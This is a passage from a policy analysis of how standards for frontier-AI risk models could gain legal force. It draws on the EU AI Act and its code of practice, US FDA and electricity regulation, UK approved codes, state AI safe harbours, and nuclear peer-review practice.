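Measure 3.4 then calls for an estimate of the harm's probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate".

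The code requires a risk model, which the Act does not clearly do, but it defines the required quality of that model almost entirely by the phrase "state of the art". The code's glossary describes this as the forefront of research, going beyond best practice, whereas the Commission's request for standards ties it to accepted good practice. A developer that used language models in place of human experts might therefore meet the code's definition because the method is new, but fail the Commission's because the method is not yet accepted practice.

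#### Its legal effect

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has adequate alternative means of complying.

The code does not create a presumption of conformity. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus now states this explicitly and says that codes have "limited legal effect". If the Commission doubted a signatory's risk model, it could find a breach without first having to rebut a presumption.

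In practice, the gap is narrower. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in August 2025, so it would be awkward for the Commission to argue that a company had followed the code and still broken the law. The Commission must also take account of commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. But Measure 3.3 is so open-ended that the Commission and a company could easily disagree about whether the company had followed it.

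#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code "general validity" in the EU. The European Parliament and Council removed that power in July 2026. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

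Articles 53 and 55 were not amended, so they still refer to an "approved" code, although the formal approval procedure has gone. Recital 41 addresses this by explaining that providers should be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. However, it cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2). Article 54 concerns authorised representatives, so the recital presumably means Article 55(2). A court would probably read it that way, but a drafter should correct the reference at the next opportunity.

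Article 55(2) lets developers rely on the code "until a harmonised standard is published". Read literally, this might mean that once the Commission cites a standard covering only risk models, developers can no longer rely on the code for anything else, such as security and incident reporting. The sensible reading is that the standard replaces the code only on the points it covers. A short amendment could make this explicit.

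#### Using the code before a standard exists

Revising the code is the quickest way to give a risk-model standard some legal weight in Europe, because it avoids the wait for a Commission request, six procedural steps and a citation. Article 56(8) directs the AI Office to encourage the revision of codes in light of emerging standards. The next version of Measure 3.3 could name XYZ 100 as one way to show that a risk model is state of the art, and specify the level needed for each decision.

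The drafters of the code could also name a standard from outside Europe, which the Commission cannot do under Article 40. The disadvantage is that a company can refuse to sign the code. It would then have to show that its own method was adequate, but it would not have to measure that method against XYZ 100.

### Common specifications

Article 41 lets the Commission write technical rules itself when the standards process fails. These "common specifications" give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and the presumption likewise applies only to the extent that they cover the duty.

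The Commission must first have asked the standards bodies for a standard. In addition, one of the following must apply:

- none of them accepted the request;
- they missed the deadline;
- the standard does not comply with the request;
- the standard deals inadequately with fundamental rights.

There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable time. If the Commission later cites a suitable standard, it must repeal the parts of the specification that overlap with it.

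The Digital Omnibus left Article 41 unchanged. The article's first condition, that the Commission has already requested a harmonised standard, is a significant obstacle for general-purpose models. The existing request covers only high-risk systems, so without a new one the Commission also cannot adopt a common specification on systemic-risk assessment as a fallback.

A common specification puts more pressure on a company than a harmonised standard does. Under Article 41(5), a company that does not follow a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the specification called for a panel of human experts, a developer that used language models instead would have to show that they were as good as the panel, not just that its risk model met the legal duty.

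In February 2026, the Commission preferred to fill the gap with guidance. It was not planning any common specifications for high-risk systems, but would reconsider if the standards proved unsatisfactory.

Article 56(9) provides another fallback. If the Commission finds a code of practice inadequate, it can set common rules for carrying out the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It could use this power without requesting a standard first, but it would have to declare that a code it has so far supported is inadequate.

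| Instrument | A developer that follows it | A developer that uses another method | Position for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | May rely on it to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Must show adequate alternative means | In use since 2025 |
| Harmonised standard | Gets a presumption on the points covered | Must show adequate alternative means | The existing request covers only high-risk systems |
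| Common specification | Gets a presumption on the points covered | Must justify that its method is at least equivalent | Not available until the Commission has requested a standard |

### Are harmonised standards part of EU law?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Critics argue that the EU lets them write what is effectively law without the openness expected of a legislature. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened that argument.

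In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The Court relied on the Commission's role in requesting such standards, monitoring the work and publishing the references. The case arose when a builder sued its supplier after stone fill swelled and cracked a youth centre in Dublin. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard that implemented the European harmonised one.

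A dispute over the meaning of a clause in a cited risk-model standard could therefore reach the Court. That is another reason to avoid phrases such as "a sufficient range of attackers" unless the standard explains them.

The Court also held that the presumption in the construction products law did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was of adequate quality under sales law. By similar reasoning, a hospital that sued an AI developer over a cyberattack would probably not lose just because the developer had followed a cited standard. The developer could still use its compliance as evidence of good practice.

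The Commission accepts that the judgment makes it responsible for detailed monitoring. It has since written guidance for its officials on checking standards, revised its template for requests and moved citations to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It tells critics that its officials control the process through the initial request and the final assessment. This is a good answer if those officials can judge the technical content. For AI, the Commission relies on its own staff instead of the outside consultants it uses in some other fields, so the AI Office would need to recruit people who understand risk models.

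### Free access

The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (C-588/21 P, 2024), involved the same American non-profit that had posted standards online in the D.C. Circuit case. Together with an Irish group, it asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, on toy safety and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court overturned the refusal, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they formed part of EU law.

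EU law is therefore clearer on this point than US law, where courts have mostly relied on fair use. Anyone affected by a cited risk-model standard could request a copy from the Commission. But the Court did not abolish the standards bodies' copyright, and in mid-2025 Pouget and colleagues considered it unclear how such litigation would affect the funding of standards through sales.

The ruling concerned finished standards. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on such documents.

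### The Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards

The letter was part of an inquiry that Anjinho had opened in September 2025 after a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and ensure a better balance of interests.

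The Commission replied that it did not hold the minutes or a list of affiliations. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer. When participants use information that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct prohibits them from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

The Commission addressed the balance of interests in JTC 21 by citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. An organisation for small businesses chairs the working group on risk management. The EU also funds groups that represent consumers, trade unions, small firms and the environment. ANEC, the consumer group, receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards. The Commission added that writing technical standards requires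 people from industry.

The survey only partly answers the complaint. A head count does not show who writes most of the text, and an "independent" expert may have clients among the companies the standard will affect. The complainants had asked for disclosure of such clients.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. She also made non-binding suggestions for greater openness, which she publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

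The complaint would be stronger for a standard on frontier AI risk models, because many of the experts work for the companies it would affect. The Commission could partly address this in advance. Its current request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report on who takes part, and a request for a risk-model standard could also require them to publish each expert's employer and relevant clients. If they refused the request, and ETSI did not accept it instead, the first condition for a common specification would be met.

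## Recognised standards, safe harbours and industry-written rules approved by a regulator

Some laws mix features of incorporation, endorsement and the EU presumption. US medical device law lets a manufacturer declare that it has followed a standard the regulator recognises. US electricity law makes industry-written rules binding once a regulator approves them. In Britain, departing from an approved safety code shifts the burden of proof in a prosecution. Texas and Colorado have AI laws with safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that follow a named framework.

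For AI, it matters who can change the standard, whether the regulator can accept only part of it, and whether the regulator ever sees the company's own risk analysis.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Under 21 U.S.C. 360d(c), the FDA can recognise "all or part" of a standard from an established standards body. A manufacturer can then meet some of the review requirements by declaring that its device conforms to the standard, or it can ignore the standard and submit other data.

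FDA must accept the declaration unless the supporting data do not show conformity or the standard does not apply to the device. It can ask for those data at any time. The manufacturer must keep them for two years after FDA classifies or approves the device, or for the device's expected life, whichever is longer.

Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard. The agency then has 60 days to accept all, part or none of it, and must publish its reasons. Only the standards body can change the text, but the FDA can withdraw its recognition by publishing a notice.

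ISO, the international standards body, issued a new edition of ISO 10993-1 in November 2025. The standard covers the biological safety of medical devices, such as whether a device's materials could be toxic to the patient. FDA recognised most of the new edition in May 2026 but left out the clause on estimating biological risk, according to NAMSA's *The FDA's Recognition of ISO 10993-1:2025* (2026). FDA's reason was that the clause conflicted with ISO 14971, the general risk-management standard for devices.

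FDA also refused to recognise three words, "consumer products or", in a clause on devices that touch the skin. Those words would have let a manufacturer treat a material as low-risk because it had long been used safely in consumer products. In its guidance, FDA accepts that argument only for certain materials.

The FDA formally announced the new edition in August, in *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards* (2026), nine months after ISO issued it. That is quick compared with the NRC, whose regulation still listed the 2021 edition of the ASME code in July 2026.

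FDA's approach is less helpful to companies when the agency rejects part of a standard. FDA gave no details of the conflict with ISO 14971, so manufacturers have to work out for themselves how to estimate biological risk in a way that FDA will accept. If FDA had written a qualification as the NRC does, manufacturers would have known what to change.

An AI regulator could likewise recognise all of XYZ 100 except its rules on estimation. But it should not rely on declarations of conformity alone. According to the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, FDA considers many standards too general for a declaration to be sufficient proof, and asks for further documents in such cases. FDA gives ISO 14971 as an example.

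A risk-model standard would have the same weakness. The developer in the hospital example could honestly declare that it had "considered all relevant attackers", and the regulator would find the mistake only by reading the risk model.

Declarations work better for laboratory tests. Under its accreditation scheme for testing laboratories, FDA normally accepts their results but can audit them and suspend a laboratory's accreditation. An AI regulator could do the same for laboratories that run controlled trials of uplift. It would then have more time to examine how a developer turned the trial results into an estimate.

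### Mandatory electricity standards

After the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 824o*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one private organisation to write and enforce them. That organisation is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The process works as follows:

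1. NERC develops a standard under rules that provide for public comment and a balance of interests.
2. It files the standard with FERC.
3. FERC can approve the standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest".
4. Once approved, the standard binds all users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid.
5. NERC can fine a company that breaks the standard, after a hearing. FERC can review the fine, and can also impose penalties itself.

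FERC's approval of each standard largely answers the objection about private lawmaking. But FERC cannot write a standard itself. If it disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back to NERC. It can also order NERC to propose a new standard or a change that addresses "a specific matter".

The *Energy Law Journal* article *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?* describes the conflict between FERC's power to demand changes to a standard and the limit on its power to rewrite one. For AI, an order to "deal with theft by insiders" would leave the solution to the standards body, while an order to "include at least one scenario in which an employee steals the system" would come close to writing the clause. A statute that borrows this arrangement should specify how detailed an order can be.

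In May 2016, FERC proposed using this power on BAL-002-2, a standard for how grid operators recover from a sudden loss of power, such as when a generating plant fails. According to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*, FERC was concerned that operators might be able to extend or delay the recovery period, and that NERC's definition of the events covered left a gap. NERC also reports to FERC each year on its progress with such directives, which makes it harder to neglect a difficult one.

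Section 824o does not require grid companies to submit their own risk analyses to FERC. NERC periodically assesses the reliability of the whole system, and FERC sees the evidence in penalty cases. A reliability standard could require a company to do a risk study, but FERC mainly reviews the standard rather than each company's analysis.

The power to order work on a specific gap would be valuable for AI. If XYZ 100 left out theft by insiders, the regulator could add its own requirement for now and order the standards body to propose a permanent one. The statute should also set a deadline for responding to such orders, which section 824o does not do.

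The rest of the arrangement would be harder to copy. NERC has to obey FERC because its status depends on FERC's certification, whereas an ordinary standards body could refuse a regulator's orders. NERC must also be independent of the companies it regulates, which would be difficult in AI because so many experts work for developers. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but an AI statute should probably omit this requirement until an equally independent body exists.

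### Approved codes of practice in the UK

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can approve practical codes that explain how to meet broad legal duties. Section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets it approve its own codes, or all or part of a code written by others. HSE must first consult the relevant government departments and get a minister's consent. It must then issue a notice naming the legal provisions that the code supports.

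If an outside author revises an approved code, the earlier version remains the approved one until HSE approves the revision. But section 15 allows regulations to refer to a document "as revised or re-issued from time to time", which Part 51 forbids in US federal regulations.

Under section 17, departing from a code is not an offence in itself. But if a prosecutor shows that a company departed from a provision relevant to a point the prosecution has to prove, the court must treat that point as proved unless it is satisfied that the company met the legal requirement in another way.

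For example, HSE introduced a new approved code for docks in April 2014, which Brightmine's *Health and safety* lists among that year's changes. If that code told port operators to separate footpaths from lorry routes, and an operator had not done so, the prosecutor would need to prove only that there was no separation. The operator would then have to show that it had met its legal duty in another way, such as by stopping all lorries while people crossed.

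Applied to AI, this rule would treat a developer that departed from the standard much as EU law does. Unlike EU law, sections 16 and 17 give no presumption of conformity to a developer that followed the standard, although following an approved code would help its defence.

That makes the British rule attractive while a standard is still immature. If XYZ 100 contained a mistake, following it would not give developers formal protection. But developers would also have less certainty, and some might see little reason to adopt an expensive standard that guaranteed them nothing.

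Section 17 shifts the burden of proof only in criminal cases, so an AI statute that relies on civil fines would have to extend the shift to civil cases. In the United States, the shift would also be legally safer there than in prosecutions, because the Constitution requires the government to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

Sections 16 and 17 do not require a company to send HSE its risk analysis, but other rules can. For example, 2015 regulations require operators of offshore oil and gas installations to submit a safety case, a documented argument that they have controlled the major risks. Sections 16 and 17 also apply under those regulations. An AI statute could likewise combine a compulsory risk model with an approved code on how to build it.

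### Safe harbours in state AI laws

#### Texas

Texas's AI law, in the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) chapter, has applied since 1 January 2026. People often describe it as protecting companies that follow NIST's AI framework, but the protection is narrower than that. A company escapes liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while it "substantially complies" with one of the following:

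- the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content;
- another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

The company can also escape liability if it discovers the violation in other ways, such as through testing or feedback, without following any framework.

NIST can change what the defence requires by publishing a new version of its profile, without any decision by Texas. No state official approves the other frameworks either, so a court might have to decide whether XYZ 100 was "recognised". The law has no procedure for accepting part of a framework. "Substantially complies" gives companies some leeway, but the law does not specify which parts they can safely skip.

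The defence would also do little to improve risk models. The law's main bans on private companies concern intentional acts, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A developer that carelessly underestimates the risk of a cyberattack has not broken these bans, so it needs no defence. The law also presumes that every company used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework, which removes another reason to adopt one.

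The attorney general can investigate after receiving a complaint through an official website. The office can request the items listed in the law, which are mostly general descriptions of the system and its safeguards, along with performance measures and known limitations. It can also request other documents it reasonably needs, which could include a risk model if the company has one, but the law does not require companies to make one.

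#### Colorado

Colorado passed a stronger version, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), and then abandoned it. The law dealt with discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a suitable framework. That framework could be NIST's AI Risk Management Framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, a recognised framework at least substantially equivalent to the law's own requirements, or one designated by the attorney general. The company had to prove that it qualified for the defence.

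The law also required companies that used high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact, and the attorney general could make them hand over the assessments within 90 days. The assessments were exempt from the state's open records law, so handing them over did not make them public.

Colorado postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May.

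The new law focuses on telling people when automated tools influence decisions about them, and on their rights to correct data and request human review. It drops the framework defence and the compulsory impact assessments. Until 2030, companies will generally get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, whether or not they follow a framework.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. The old statute formally remains law until then. But only the attorney general can enforce it, and he said that he would not do so over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026), so any company is unlikely to have had to use the defence.

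Colorado's old defence rewarded companies for finding their own mistakes, which is still a useful idea. If a developer discovers that it has overlooked 20 criminal groups, the threat of a fine gives it a reason to hide the mistake. A statute could waive the fine if the developer promptly reports the mistake and corrects the risk model. The regulator should still be able to hold back the AI system until the model is corrected, because an honest mistake can be as dangerous as a deliberate one.

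### What an AI statute could borrow

| Arrangement | Who can change the standard? | Can the regulator accept part of it? | Does the regulator see the company's risk analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA recognition | The standards body. FDA controls only what it recognises | Yes, down to a few words | It can request the data behind a declaration at any time |
| US electricity standards | NERC, with FERC's approval | FERC can object to part, but must send the standard back | Not routinely |
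| UK approved codes | The code's author, with HSE's approval and a minister's consent | Yes, for codes written by others | Only where other rules require it |
| Texas safe harbour | NIST or another framework's author, without state approval | No procedure for it | Possibly, in an investigation that follows a complaint |
| Colorado's 2024 safe harbour (being replaced) | The framework's author. The attorney general could designate other frameworks | No express procedure for it | Yes, on request, from companies that used high-risk systems |

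The most useful feature to borrow is FDA's combination of partial recognition and access to the supporting data. A regulator could start using the sound parts of a new standard without vouching for the rest, and could check whether a developer had really followed them. For AI, the developer should have to submit its risk model with the declaration:

> The regulator may recognise all or part of a standard for risk models. It must publish its reasons and, for any part it rejects, describe what it would accept instead. A developer that relies on a recognised standard must declare which requirements its risk model meets and at which level, and must submit the full risk model with the declaration. The regulator may request the supporting evidence at any time, and may find the risk model inadequate despite the declaration.

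Requiring the regulator to describe an acceptable alternative would avoid the uncertainty that FDA created over biological risk. The regulator should still be able to reject a bad method before anyone has found a good one. It could then ask the developer for a cautious upper estimate and an explanation of how the developer reached it.

The draft's last sentence departs from the FDA model, under which the agency must normally accept a declaration if the data support it. A developer could meet every recognised requirement and still have a poor risk model, particularly if the regulator had recognised only the requirements on scenarios and assumptions. Developers will object that this departure leaves them too little certainty. The regulator could reassure them by agreeing not to reopen points that a recognised requirement covers, unless new evidence shows that the requirement is wrong.

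## Reviewing a developer's risk model against graded requirements

Whichever route gives the standard legal force, somebody eventually has to read a developer's risk model and decide whether it is good enough. The NRC's procedure for this starts from the decision at stake, not from the PRA:

1. The company names the decision it wants.
2. It identifies the parts of its PRA that the decision depends on.
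3. It works out which capability category each requirement needs for that decision.
4. Independent peer reviewers check the PRA against the standard.
5. The company resolves their findings, or shows that they do not affect the decision.
6. NRC staff examine the key assumptions, which are those that could change the decision if another reasonable assumption replaced them.

The order of these steps can vary. A company can have its PRA peer reviewed once and use it for many requests, as long as the review is current.

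### Starting from the decision

Suppose a nuclear plant has two backup cooling pumps, and its licence lets it run for three days while one is under repair. The company wants fourteen days. Under the NRC's guide, the company describes what the change affects, traces how those effects could lead to an accident, and identifies the parts of the PRA they affect. Those parts include the pump under repair and every other event in the accident sequences where that pump appears, such as a failure of the second pump. The company also specifies which results it will compare with the NRC's acceptance guidelines, and how.

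If the PRA leaves out something relevant, such as earthquakes, the company can take extra precautions, limit the change to conditions that the PRA covers, or do a bounding analysis (a cautious calculation of how large the missing risk could plausibly be). But NRC staff expect a quantitative assessment of any risk that the company cannot show to be insignificant to the decision.

The same approach would work for AI. Suppose the developer in the hospital example wants to give its system a tool that scans networks for weaknesses. The tool could raise the number of groups able to attack, their chance of getting in and their chance of spreading unnoticed. It would probably not change the cost of each successful attack, so a reviewer would spend most of the time on the first three estimates.

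Reviews should begin well before release. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers update their main risk assessments whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. It points out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. A regulator could therefore require a review before a large training run and before the first internal use, when changing course is still easy.

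### What separates the categories

The nuclear capability categories differ in how detailed the PRA is, how much it uses plant-specific rather than generic information, and how realistically it represents the plant's response to an accident. In the 2009 edition of the nuclear standard, a Category I PRA can rely largely on generic data. Category II calls for plant-specific data on the significant contributors to risk, and Category III extends this to all contributors where such data exist.

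One requirement concerns precursors, minor events that hint at how a serious accident could begin. If debris has clogged a plant's water intake, for example, analysts might need to add the loss of the intake to their list of possible accidents. A company must search its own operating history for such events to meet Category II, but not to meet Category I. An AI standard could similarly require developers at the higher level to search their own records for failed or partly successful attempts at misuse.

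The required category can differ between parts of the company's PRA. For the pump request, the company might need Category II for the pumps' failure rates but only Category I for a part that barely affects the result.

NRC staff expect Category II to suffice for most uses because it represents current good practice. They define good practice as practice that the nuclear industry widely accepts and uses, that publicly available analyses have shown to be technically acceptable, and that the NRC accepts. Category II is sometimes not enough, as with the pipe inspections mentioned earlier.

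The need to match a PRA to a decision also explains some of the NRC's vocabulary. An internal dissent, DPO-2016-001, concerned the language of the agency's guides. According to the NRC, several guidance documents had used "PRA quality" and "technical adequacy" interchangeably, and sometimes incorrectly. In resolving the dissent, the NRC told staff to use "PRA acceptability" instead, which it now determines separately for each use of a PRA. An AI statute should likewise require a risk model that is adequate for a named decision, because a general requirement for a "high-quality" model would lead to disputes about which uses the model had to be good enough for.

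For AI, the levels might look like this, using the two levels of the imaginary standard XYZ 100:

| Decision | Suggested level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which safeguard to build first | Level 1 | A rough ranking of the steps in an attack is enough |
| Running a small internal trial | Level 1, but Level 2 for theft by employees and for the system escaping the developer's control | Outsiders cannot use the system yet, but these two risks already exist |
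| Releasing the system through the developer's own service | Level 2 | Many more people could misuse it |
| Publishing the model's weights | Level 2, plus scenarios in which users remove the safeguards | The developer cannot take the weights back |
| Showing that a system is below a legal risk limit | Level 2, with a cautious upper estimate | The true risk could be above the limit even if the middle estimate is below it |

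The second row shows why the rule should set a level for each requirement. If it set Level 1 for every requirement in internal trials, developers could use the weakest permitted analysis for the risks that matter most at that stage.

### When a requirement counts as met

The nuclear standard has two layers of technical requirements. High-level requirements state the objective of each analysis in general terms, and a company should meet them whatever the category. Reviewers use the supporting requirements, such as collecting failure data from the plant, to judge whether the company has met the objective.

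A requirement about process, such as holding a peer review, is usually simple to judge. Technical requirements are harder because many of them apply repeatedly. A rule on failure data, for example, applies to every failure rate in the PRA. The NRC's guide adds to the earlier distinction between isolated mistakes and systematic failures that the company must have followed the requirement in most cases. Its example of a systematic failure is a PRA that never defines component boundaries, so nobody can tell whether a "pump failure" includes a failure of the pump's motor.

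Suppose XYZ 100 requires evidence for every estimate, and a developer's risk model contains 60 estimates. If the developer overlooked the evidence for three unrelated estimates, it has still met the requirement. If those three are the risk model's only estimates of the number of attackers, the failure looks systematic. If the developer gave evidence for only 31 of the 60 estimates, it covered a majority, but 29 omissions are too many to be isolated mistakes.

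An AI regulator should keep the NRC's rule that a company must deal with even isolated mistakes, because in a risk model that needs 60 estimates, a single missing one can matter more than the other 59. It should also ask reviewers to record how many estimates they checked, since finding no problems in five of them is weak evidence about the other 55.

### Who does the peer review

Nuclear peer reviewers may not review any part of a PRA that they or their current immediate boss built or supervised. They need experience doing the kind of analysis they are reviewing, not just reviewing it. The team as a whole must cover all the technical elements. Reviewers check whether the company chose suitable methods and applied them correctly. They also compare the results with those of similar plants, and walk through the plant where its layout matters, for example to see whether a flood in one room could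 reach equipment in the next.

For AI, the equivalent of a walk through the plant would be to use the system with the same tools and safeguards that its users will have. Some reviewers would need deeper access. Ziosi and colleagues report that testing only a system's outputs can miss risks and is insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment, although developers worry that deeper access could expose their secrets. The level of access should depend on the requirement. A reviewer can question the risk model's estimate of the number of criminal groups without access to the AI system, but may need to examine the system's inner workings to check a claim that users cannot remove its safeguards.

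Qualified reviewers will be scarce. Participants at the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues noted that few people understand both a field such as biological weapons and the development of AI. A team could get around this by combining, say, a hospital security specialist, an AI evaluator and a risk analyst. Its members could come from:

- independent testing organisations, although only a handful have the skills and computing power for rigorous work;
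- universities, whose researchers may lack security clearance or recent experience of frontier systems;
- government institutes, which can handle secret information but may be short of staff;
- rival developers, whose employees know the technology best but would see a competitor's secrets.

A critic could also reasonably say that rival companies have a shared interest in reviewing each other's models leniently. The same objection applies to nuclear power, where the rules on independence prevent engineers from judging their own work but do not require reviewers to come from outside the industry. Reactor owners' groups and other industry organisations developed the review process, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the guidance that the NRC endorses. The NRC has some protection because its staff examine the key assumptions themselves and can audit the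 rest.

This would be a bigger problem in AI because there are only about five frontier laboratories, so pairs of companies would soon be reviewing each other.

Independent organisations can also have conflicts of interest. Ziosi and colleagues describe research on early AI audits that companies called "external" even though the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes stop the assessor from publishing bad results. The auditors that the White House wants frontier developers to hire could easily have the same weakness. Proposed remedies include:

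- a list of auditors managed by the regulator, with rotating assignments;
- public or pooled funding;
- public declarations of conflicts of interest;
- a legal right to publish critical findings.

The first two would help most, because the developer would not choose the reviewer or control the payment. The regulator should also bar anyone who helped to build a risk model from reviewing it. Workshop participants went further and said that the same organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. This stricter rule would exclude many of the best candidates, because the field is so small. A workable compromise might be to require a fixed gap, such as two years, since the reviewer's last paid work for that developer.

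### Resolving the findings

When nuclear peer reviewers find a deficiency, they record it as a finding. The company can correct the PRA and then ask an independent team to use an NRC-endorsed process to confirm that the correction resolves the finding. NRC staff do not normally need to repeat that work, but they may observe the team or audit its report.

The nuclear standard does not require a company to close all its findings before it uses the PRA, but the company must assess how each open finding affects the request, make any necessary changes first and document its reasons. The company usually supports its assessment with a sensitivity study, which reruns the PRA with a different input to see whether the important results change. The rule is stricter for newly developed methods, which a company generally cannot use in a licensing request while a finding about the method itself is open.

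Ten years after the NRC issued the first version of its guide, a working group at the agency (NRC 2014) reported that there was still no explicit guidance on closing peer-review findings, although existing guidance explained how to use peer reviews in a request. The agency was still discussing industry comments on closing findings in its *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Response Concerning Industry Comments* (2016), and it accepted an industry process in May 2017. Until then, an old finding could come up again in each new request. An AI regulator should publish a closing procedure before the first peer review.

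#### What companies did with their findings

*Seismic PRA Peer Review Findings* (Fong and Pfefferkorn, 2016) offers a rare look at how companies responded to findings. Fong and Pfefferkorn, both NRC staff members, presented lessons from earlier requests, using real findings modified for illustration. When NRC staff could not tell from a company's documents that it had met a requirement, they generally had to ask for more information. Better explanations would have avoided many of these requests.

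A common weakness was to assert that a problem did not matter without justifying the claim. Peer reviewers criticised one company for using old data. Its own equipment failure data were ten years old, but it replied that "minor changes" in failure rates would have a "negligible impact", without defining either term. Another company had left a flood out of its probabilistic risk assessment because operators would have time to stop the water. Reviewers objected that operators could fail even with enough time. The company agreed to add the flood but did not explain why it expected the effect to be minimal.

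Similarly, if a reviewer pointed out that the developer in the hospital example had overlooked 20 criminal groups, the developer might say that it expected the effect to be small. But adding those groups raises the estimate by $15 million a year. XYZ 100 should therefore require a developer to rerun the risk model before it calls a finding unimportant.

Other companies gave good answers. One had not documented the importance of individual equipment failures and human errors, so it met that requirement only at Category I. It explained that a reader could work these out from the PRA's results and that the missing documentation did not change those results, and Fong and Pfefferkorn considered this sufficient. In another case, reviewers wanted written proof that analysts had checked the less important accident sequences. The company replied that its analysts had done the checks and that the standard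 did not require a record of them. The NRC staff agreed. Reviewers can ask for too much, so developers also need a way to contest a finding.

The presentation also includes a warning that cautious assumptions can make a change look safer than it is if the company applies them to the starting point. In the hospital example, suppose the developer cautiously assumes that criminals without AI get in 60% of the time instead of 50%. The expected harm without AI rises from $20 million to $24 million, so the AI system's uplift falls from $25 million to $21 million. A reviewer should check whether each "cautious" assumption raises or lowers the estimated uplift.

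These examples show that NRC staff did not simply accept the industry's paperwork. A better test of the system would be how many serious errors the peer reviewers missed, which the examples do not show. A regulator could measure this by choosing a few risk models at random each year, having a second team review them without seeing the first team's report, and comparing the findings.

Without such checks, a review can turn into what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already believes. The risk is highest when the review happens a week before a planned release, because a serious finding would then be very expensive for the developer.

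### Examining the key assumptions

Even a PRA that meets every requirement can contain debatable assumptions, because two analysts can follow the same standard and make different choices. NRC staff therefore expect a company to list its key assumptions, report what the peer reviewers thought of them and test how changing them affects the results. The company should change assumptions one at a time and in sensible combinations, since two assumptions may matter only when they change together.

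A company may be able to skip further tests of an assumption if it follows a consensus method, meaning one the NRC has used or accepted for that purpose. AI has hardly any such methods, so almost every important assumption in an AI risk model would remain open to question.

A good way to examine an assumption is to ask how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. In the hospital example, the system stays below the $15 million threshold for uplift if up to six new criminal groups join in and exceeds it if seven do. The regulator only needs to judge whether seven is plausible, and a panel of experts can answer that much more easily than they can estimate the exact number.

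### What to submit and what to keep

The NRC distinguishes between documents that a company submits with its request and documents that it keeps for audits and inspections. The submission includes:

- a summary of the method;
- evidence that the relevant parts of the PRA meet the endorsed standard;
- the key assumptions, with the peer reviewers' opinion of them;
- an explanation of how the company dealt with the relevant findings;
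- any relevant part that falls below the category the decision needs;
- changes to the plant that the PRA does not yet reflect.

The company keeps the PRA's full documentation, the complete peer review results and a history of changes.

This division works because NRC staff can rely on a mature standard and an established review process. An AI regulator would have neither at first, which is one more reason for developers to submit the whole risk model. The regulator could later relax this requirement for parts that rarely cause problems.

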